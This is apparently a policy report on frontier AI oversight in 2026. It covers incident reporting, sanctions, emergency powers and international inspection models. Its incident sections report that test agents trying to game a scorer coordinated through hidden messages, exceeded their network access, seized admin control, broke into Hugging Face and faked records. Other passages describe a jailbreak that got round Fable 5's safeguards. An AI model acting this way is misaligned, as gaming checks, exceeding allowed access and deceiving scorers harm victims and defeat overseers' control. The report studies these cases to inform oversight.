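The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would write testing requirements into federal law. Third Way thinks either CAISI or IVOs could do compulsory vetting before release, but only if CAISI is properly funded. The government needs people who can recognise a bad audit even if private organisations do all the testing.

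## What happens after an incident or a failed inspection

When an inspection or an accident exposes a serious problem, somebody has to find out why it happened and decide what the developer must do about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI largely decided what to shut down and whom to let in to investigate. By contrast, US government action a month earlier had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours over a reported weakness in their safeguards.

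### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its systems before the party responsible knew about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by a system of autonomous AI agents that reached internal data and login credentials. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it. Its staff first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the work because the evidence contained attack commands. They then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

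OpenAI later published its own timeline. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and discovered that they had been tracing some of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before. Around 26 May, one team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages and had internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

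OpenAI took the store offline, changed its security settings and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

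### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions the parties agreed on 29 July, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

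On their first visits, the three researchers worked from about 285 records of agents' work, selected by OpenAI by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers could read the agents' full reasoning and question staff, but they could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of the work.

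The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. Many had been attempting impossible tasks. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw, and the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

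The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI (2026) had said on 21 July that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore probably not have prevented the attack.

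The agreement did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. Some of the evidence was also unreliable. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked while practising ways to deceive the scorer, and the researchers could not rule out subtler fakes. They had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

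Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left the agents' exact instructions out of its 37-page report. METR partly fills this gap by confirming that the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. A fuller inquiry would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether OpenAI's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

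### Investigating without assigning blame

Aviation authorities have long separated investigating crashes from punishing those responsible. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes. Manufacturers and airlines lend the NTSB their experts, but the board controls what it publishes. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and lawyers may not use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These limits give people less reason to hide mistakes from investigators.

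The same separation applies to near misses. Pilots and mechanics can report their own errors confidentially to a NASA programme, and the FAA generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar programme for AI might have encouraged someone at OpenAI to tell outsiders about the 27 June alert before the agents reached Hugging Face.

METR was in a much weaker position than the NTSB. Its researchers disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An AI investigation board with legal powers would avoid that worry, but the agents it investigated could still tamper with the records, a problem crash investigators rarely have.

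### Who must report, and how soon

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026. When a developer discloses a breach, outsiders depend on the developer to notice the problem and describe it accurately. The Australian government learned only months later about an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers the problem can't prevent such a delay if the company notices late.

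California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a victim like Hugging Face doesn't have to wait for the developer to report. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to tell the state's new oversight office.

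The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The code of practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The date from which a deadline is counted can matter more than the number of days allowed. The table applies the deadlines to three dates in OpenAI's timeline, assuming each law was in force and covered the event.

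| Start of the clock | What OpenAI's staff had found | New York, 72 hours | EU code, five days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network during a test | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the software store | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Agents probably behind the Hugging Face attack | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

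A New York report on the first alert would have reached officials 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A California report would have arrived in the middle of the attack. If the reporting periods instead started on 20 July, OpenAI's public statement the next day came before every deadline.

However, the state laws might not cover the breach. Because it injured nobody, coverage would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The agents faked records, but in the cases METR saw, they meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control. The EU rules are broader, but they may not cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage.

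The Trump administration has demanded reports without passing such a rule. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so there is no published deadline for reporting or penalty for reporting late.

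### Sanctions from publication to shutdown

| Measure | Legal basis | Amount or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | SB 53 | Yearly state summary of incidents, without company names |
| Fine | SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Fine | RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Fine | EU AI Act, Article 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
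| Order to fix | EU AI Act, Article 93 | The developer must comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU AI Act, Article 93 | The model partly or wholly leaves the EU market |
| Suspension through a licence requirement | US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | No access for foreign nationals without a licence; fines and up to 20 years in prison for violations |
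| Shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | A capability to turn a model off |

Publication could be a useful mild sanction because customers and insurers would react to it. California leaves companies' names out of what it publishes, which removes most of this effect but may make developers more willing to report.

The state fines punish a company for breaches of duty, such as failing to report or ignoring its own safety framework, not for the harm itself. They are also small for a large developer. A company with $10 billion in turnover could owe up to $300 million under the EU's 3% limit, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Federal agencies can also use older laws. The Cato Institute cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

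Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest published power to take a frontier model off the market. Before using it, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can make the developer's own commitments binding. It can order measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. A developer that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine under Article 101, but the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

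A shutdown capability like the one in the Kill Switch bill is harder to provide than it sounds. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind the attack. They later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A developer therefore needs a complete list of the copies of its models before it can promise to stop them, and an inspector could check that list in advance.

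### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials had not objected.

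On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat".

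The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

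Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. According to the Harvard Law Review, the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to identify its legal authority and explain its evaluation method.

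The department's authority to issue the directive was open to doubt. The department regularly sends private letters under its export rules to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere. Anthropic's customers also send requests to the model over the internet without receiving the model itself, and export lawyers disagree about whether answering a request counts as an export.

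The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter on Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards", without saying what these were. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the approved organisations as major US firms and government agencies, so foreign allies still had to wait. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

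According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's method led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power.

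Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government's response was disproportionate. Officials could have settled the matter by publishing their own comparison with other models, but they gave only general reasons. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick's notice referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. It did not specify how large those risks had been or what level would be acceptable.

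### Whether emergency powers can be fair

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anyone who learned the bypass could have used it at once, and a later fix would not undo an attack. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order if it had paused access or moved to fix the problem. The Hugging Face breach a month later strengthens that case, because hundreds of agents adopted one new method of attack within hours, too quickly for a hearing that took weeks to be of any use.

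The Cato Institute objects that when the executive publishes no reasons for such an order, the company has nothing to challenge in court. The 2018 export control law also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agency actions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that is slow and uncertain. Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Without published reasons, neither the company nor the government could show whether that suspicion was correct.

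The Fable case supports the critics more than the officials. The need for speed explains why the government acted on a Friday evening, but not why it withheld its reasons from the company it wanted to fix the problem, or why the models stayed restricted for 18 days. An export licence was also a poor tool because it restricted people by nationality. On paper, an American criminal could keep using Fable 5 while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not.

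An emergency power can come with a quick appeal, as it does in US aviation law. The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate immediately if safety requires it. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. The suspension normally stays in force in the meantime, so the appeal doesn't make passengers less safe. The board must decide the whole case within 60 days.

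A fair procedure for AI would also need published criteria. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A developer should not score its own model, but CAISI could. It could test the first criterion by putting the same requests to other public models, which should take hours or days. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would have scored low.

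The order should state the danger, in a confidential annex if necessary, and what the company must do to get the order lifted. It should expire after a short period unless officials confirm it with test results, and the public should get a redacted version. A reviewing body would need technical staff with security clearance, which would cost money even in years without an emergency. On the FAA's timetable, a ruling on whether there was an emergency could have reached Anthropic by 19 June, 11 days before the government lifted the controls.

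## How national and international bodies could divide the work

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, customers in every other country also lost access, although their governments had no formal part in the decision. A company can sell a model worldwide from the day of its release, but inspectors normally have powers only in their own country. Suppose a developer trains a model in the United States, runs it on servers in Ireland and sells it to a bank in Kenya. Officials in all three countries have reasons to check it, but three full inspections would repeat much of the work, and Kenya might struggle to staff even one.

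Governments would have seven tasks to share out: assessing the science, writing standards, testing individual models, approving or licensing them, passing on alerts about incidents, verifying that countries are keeping their promises, and enforcing the rules.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, made an early attempt to sort out such tasks in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They described four possible bodies. A commission of experts would assess risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint research project would work on safety. Ho and colleagues expected the governance organisation to have trouble writing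 standards quickly enough and persuading countries to join.

Most proposals for international inspection borrow from aviation, nuclear energy or medicines, where governments have divided the same tasks in different ways.

| Task | Aviation | Nuclear energy | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Expert panels of the international agency | The international agency and national laboratories | The company's trials, which the authority reviews |
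| Standards | The international agency | The international agency | National authorities, which have aligned many of their rules |
| Testing | Manufacturers and national regulators | International inspectors measure the material | The company |
| Approval | National regulators | National regulators license the plants | National or EU authorities |
| Incident alerts | Countries tell one another and the agency | Countries tell one another and the agency | Companies and doctors tell the authority |
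| Verification | The agency audits national regulators | The agency inspects sites | Authorities inspect factories, including some abroad |
| Enforcement | National regulators; other countries can refuse flights | The agency can refer a country to the UN Security Council | The authority withdraws the product |

### The aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that grew out of a conference in Chicago in 1944. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, while the United States, which led the world in building aircraft, wanted open competition. The two countries never settled this, but delegates agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Regroup Playbook suggests that governments likewise agree on technical matters for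 AI and leave disputes over export controls and access to computing power to separate deals.

ICAO's standards now fill 19 annexes to the Chicago treaty. National regulators turn these standards into law, certify aircraft and inspect airlines. ICAO then audits the regulators, checking whether each country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and records showing that its regulator does its job. ICAO doesn't inspect airlines itself and can't ground a plane.

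The pressure to comply with ICAO's standards comes from other countries. In 2015 ICAO's auditors reported serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States imposed its own restrictions that December. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed applying this method to AI. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions (countries or blocs with their own laws) and leave them to regulate companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Developers would then have a commercial reason to want strict regulation at home, because without it they would lose customers abroad.

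An auditor who applied this test to the United States today would find that CAISI has no legal right to demand a model, and would probably have to refuse certification. Other countries would then have to give up most of the leading models or ignore their own rule. The import ban would also be hard to apply to goods, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with help from an uncertified model. The ban would be easier to apply to the models themselves, since a government can order a cloud company to stop offering one.

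### The nuclear model

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons keep accounts of their nuclear material and report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh the material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. If a country's accounts don't match what the inspectors find, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

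Inspectors can find evidence of a violation, but that may not stop a determined government. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took samples suggesting that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Nuclear material accounting is also harder to adapt to AI than inspection visits are. Inspectors can measure the shortfall when plutonium is stolen, but a thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves no shortfall. Regroup Playbook says this makes nuclear-style verification of AI nearly impossible.

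Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that although a trained model may be intangible, training it requires enormous data centres and scarce chips. He notes that each product restricted by the main nuclear export-control group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. This argument is strong for large training runs but weaker for distilled models, which need far less computation, and for weights that someone has already stolen or published.

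Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes four institutions, each of which makes the next easier to build. Countries would first set their own rules, requiring risk assessments before large training runs, better security, reports on how data centres use their chips, and a regulator's decision before release. An International AI Agency would align these national rules and monitor compliance. It could start by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later audit data centres.

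A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries by barring those whose regulation the agency had not certified from importing advanced chips. Belfield's agency would therefore certify countries as well as examine companies and their facilities. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint public-private project. The agency would then have fewer developers to watch, but the governments running the project would be among its most powerful members.

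Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. He completed the paper in September 2024, when Biden's executive order was in force and he could describe frontier regulation as US government policy. He also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if it didn't.

Copying the inspection rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a serious flaw in an AI system. The treaty requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France accept them only at sites they volunteer. If an AI agency made the same bargain with the leading AI powers, it would have no right to inspect the places where developers train most frontier models.

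Belfield's agency would, however, promote peaceful uses of AI as well as carrying out inspections. The IAEA checks for nuclear weapons, but it also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, which has helped it attract members. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. A country with no frontier developer has little to gain from being inspected, but it might join an AI agency that offered training, computing power or access to models.

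### The medicines model

In an interview published on 3 November 2026, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for an international authority inspired by the control of medicines. According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, companies would have to supply evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms before they could sell it.

A drug company runs trials, sends the results to an authority and waits for a decision. The authority's scientists check the data, inspect factories and decide which uses to allow. Afterwards they collect reports of side effects and can withdraw the drug.

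No world authority approves medicines, so Hinton's idea would go further than the system it is modelled on. The closest equivalent is a World Health Organization programme that assesses selected medicines and vaccines. Countries with few specialists can rely on its reports, but each country still makes its own approval decisions.

A medicine also changes much less than a model after approval. Libnanews points out that a general model can serve very different purposes and receive new tools after release, so an approval would have to specify the uses and conditions the authority had examined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, by which time a frontier developer would often have a newer model.

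Like other reviews before release, this one would miss any earlier use of the model inside the company. Belfield considers requiring a licence before training as a later stage of national regulation. This would address internal use, but officials would have to decide whether to grant the licence before anyone could test the model.

### One model in three countries

Under the aviation approach, the American regulator would do most of the inspection of the AI model that the Kenyan bank wants to buy. Its inspectors would test the model, read the developer's records, interview staff and certify a particular version. Ireland and Kenya would accept the certificate because an international body had audited the American regulator.

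The other two countries would check what the Americans could not easily see. Officials in Ireland would confirm that the servers run the certified version with its filters switched on, and that thieves can't easily reach the weights. The EU AI Office would join them if the developer also sells the model in Europe. Kenya's banking regulator would examine how the bank uses the model, including whether an AI agent can move customers' money without a person's approval.

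Suppose an agent at the bank then goes beyond its instructions and breaks into a payments company in Nairobi. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built or operated the aircraft may send representatives. Under the same rules for AI, Kenya would lead, with American and Irish officials taking part and the developer's engineers advising them. Unlike OpenAI in the Hugging Face inquiry, the developer would not help set the terms.

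The arrangement fails at the first step if the United States has no regulator that passes the audit. Kenya could accept a European inspection instead, if one existed. Otherwise it would have to test the model itself, refuse it, or let it in unchecked.

Under the medicines model, the developer would apply to a Kenyan authority to sell the model in Kenya and would not need American permission. It would submit its test results to the authority, which could review them or rely on a report from a body like the WHO. The authority might approve the model for answering customers' questions but not for making payments. After the break-in, it could suspend approval, but the servers in Ireland would keep running for customers elsewhere.

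Kenya would have more control under this arrangement, but only over its own market. No Kenyan official could look at the training run or find out what the developer's staff do with the model in California. The developer might also decide that Kenya was too small a market to justify an application, as drug companies sometimes do, in which case Kenyans would have to wait for the model.

### Which harms belong at which level

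Rules on content are best set nationally, because countries restrict different things. China requires providers to keep their models from harming the national image, while American judges have struck down laws against deceptive political videos. A world body defining misinformation would have to either adopt one country's view or use wording too vague to test. It could still publish a common method for measuring how persuasive a model is and let each country decide what result is acceptable.

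Catastrophic risks are better suited to shared thresholds, because a pathogen or an autonomous cyberattack can reach countries that had no say over the model. If each country sets its own limit, a developer can train wherever the limit is least strict. But countries can share a threshold only if they use the same test and define its terms the same way. UK AISI and Irregular, for example, may have meant different things by "hardened".

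The size of the harm is also difficult to standardise. The American state laws set the financial threshold at $1 billion, which is nearly 1% of Kenya's annual output of roughly $120 billion. The same share of US output would be well over $200 billion. An international definition could set the threshold as a share of the affected country's economy, so that it included disasters in smaller economies.

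Countries need to work together on cyber incidents from the start, because an attack may begin in one country, pass through servers in another and do damage in a third. Technical teams should be able to warn one another and compare evidence directly, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July, without waiting for diplomats to agree on whether an incident is serious.

In April 1986, the Soviet authorities were slow to warn neighbouring countries about the Chernobyl disaster. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents. They agreed quickly partly because the treaty required them to share information and do little else. A similar treaty for AI would not settle who inspects whom, but under one the Australian government could have learned sooner about the incident involving Medicare.

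### Where the negotiations stand

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at the UN. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

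Reports differ on how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names but represents 20 countries, including Ireland and Kenya, because two of the names are Finnish leaders and one is the president of the European Commission. Regroup Playbook later put the number at more than 30, which may be right, because the appeal stayed open to other leaders.

*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the appeal's launch, and that the appeal is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. The United States and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

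Singapore made a more specific proposal on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said countries should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* explains that such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN's climate convention did. Countries negotiate the detailed duties later. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the first binding emissions targets in 1997.

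Balakrishnan pointed to two existing bodies as models, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He thought countries that don't trust one another could begin with comparable test methods and quick reports of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. This seems a sensible place to start, because an inspectorate would need both anyway. His list of risks suits an inspectorate less well. Along with loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, it includes economic and political upheaval, which no inspector could find by testing a model.

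By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for all countries but doesn't inspect or regulate anyone.

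The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could do the scientific assessment. It released its first single-topic brief on the day the Finnish-Norwegian appeal appeared, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel has called the Hugging Face breach one of the clearest warnings yet of how people could lose control of AI. But it did not help investigate the breach, so it depends on evidence that companies and their chosen evaluators release.

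Work on standards has gone further. The ITU group that writes security standards increased its projects on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. The projects cover matters such as how an agent proves its identity, what records it leaves and how someone can suspend it. As Biometric Update points out, technical standards can't determine who must follow them or what happens to those who don't.

The main international link for testing is the network of national AI institutes that ten countries and the EU agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The UK government announced that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor incidents. The founding members included the United States but not China. The network has no power to demand access to a model, so it can only pool what its members learn through their own laws or agreements.

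President Emmanuel Macron of France organised another declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, on 9 November. The Canadian government's list of signatories includes six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also lists Japan as a signatory. Japan's prime minister joined the discussions but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

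The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways to shut down a model. Signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

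Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks these efforts distract from what governments could do now. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and existing laws against hacking. He is right that neither has to wait for a treaty. But their enforcement would do little for Kenya if EU and US officials kept their findings secret.

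### Everyone, or a small club

A treaty open to all countries has a claim to legitimacy because people everywhere use the models and could be harmed by them. Universal membership also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by moving to another country. But each additional country slows agreement, and a government that wants no inspections can join the negotiations to weaken the rules.

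A small group of governments could act sooner. Belfield estimates that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, so in principle very few governments would need to agree. But the United States and China would have to be among them. The 20 countries on the September list could meet right away, but none of the companies that signed the White House accord is based in any of them.

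These countries have leverage because many are large customers. If they and the rest of the EU refused to buy uninspected models, American developers would have a strong reason to accept inspection even if the US government opposed it. But the countries would also lose useful software and risk retaliation from a US administration that has rejected international control. If they instead began by jointly demanding inspection reports, without a ban, they could keep using the software, face less risk of retaliation, and learn whether the companies will cooperate.

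Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups deal with urgent risks and broader ones build lasting agreement, but they warn that a small group may find it harder to bring in others later. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has managed to do so. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards, largely because banks are wary of countries on its warning lists.

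FATF also shows why countries resent clubs they don't belong to. In February 2024 it put Kenya on its list for increased monitoring, although Kenya was not a member and had only an indirect say in the standards through a regional group. Balakrishnan wants all countries to have a meaningful role in AI rules, and an AI club could offer this by giving non-members seats on the committees that write its tests. This would also improve the tests, since Kenyan officials, for example, know which local systems an attacker would target.

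Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. He once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the main economies but has no treaty behind it and no power to fine banks. A similar board for AI could probably begin work within months, though it could do little about a member that ignored it.

### Accepting another country's inspection

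Mutual recognition would let Kenya rely on American or European inspections, which would save it money and scarce expertise. Without it, ten governments that each took 30 days to examine a model, one after another, would delay its release by 300 days. They could work at the same time, but the developer would then have to support ten teams and protect its secrets from all of them.

Repeated testing sometimes catches what one inspector missed. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children. If the United States had recognised the European decisions, many more American families would have been affected.

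A more recent warning comes from aviation, where regulators in other countries relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane before the United States did, and European officials reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again.

A second inspection helps most when it differs from the first. Suppose each of two inspectors has an 80% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their chances are independent, at least one will find it 96% of the time. If the second inspector puts the same questions to the same version of the model, the combined chance may stay close to 80%. Countries could therefore accept one another's routine test results and repeat only the most important tests, using different methods.

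Local tests would also be worth keeping, because a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss it in another language, and an American inspector may never try a model in Swahili. A Kenyan team could run that test through an ordinary customer account, without access to the model's weights.

Since 2019, the United States and the EU have accepted each other's routine inspections of factories that make human medicines, but each still decides which drugs to approve. A country could similarly accept foreign findings about an AI developer's security and record-keeping while making its own decision about the model and keeping the right to suspend the model after an incident.

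The inspector's report would have to identify the exact model version, the active safeguards, the amount of computation allowed and anything the developer withheld. The receiving country would also need to know who chose and paid the inspector. The secrecy around Executive Order 14409 would make it hard for an American result to meet these conditions. Kenyan officials could be told that a model had passed without being able to judge what the inspection had involved.

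## How rival states could verify each other's compliance

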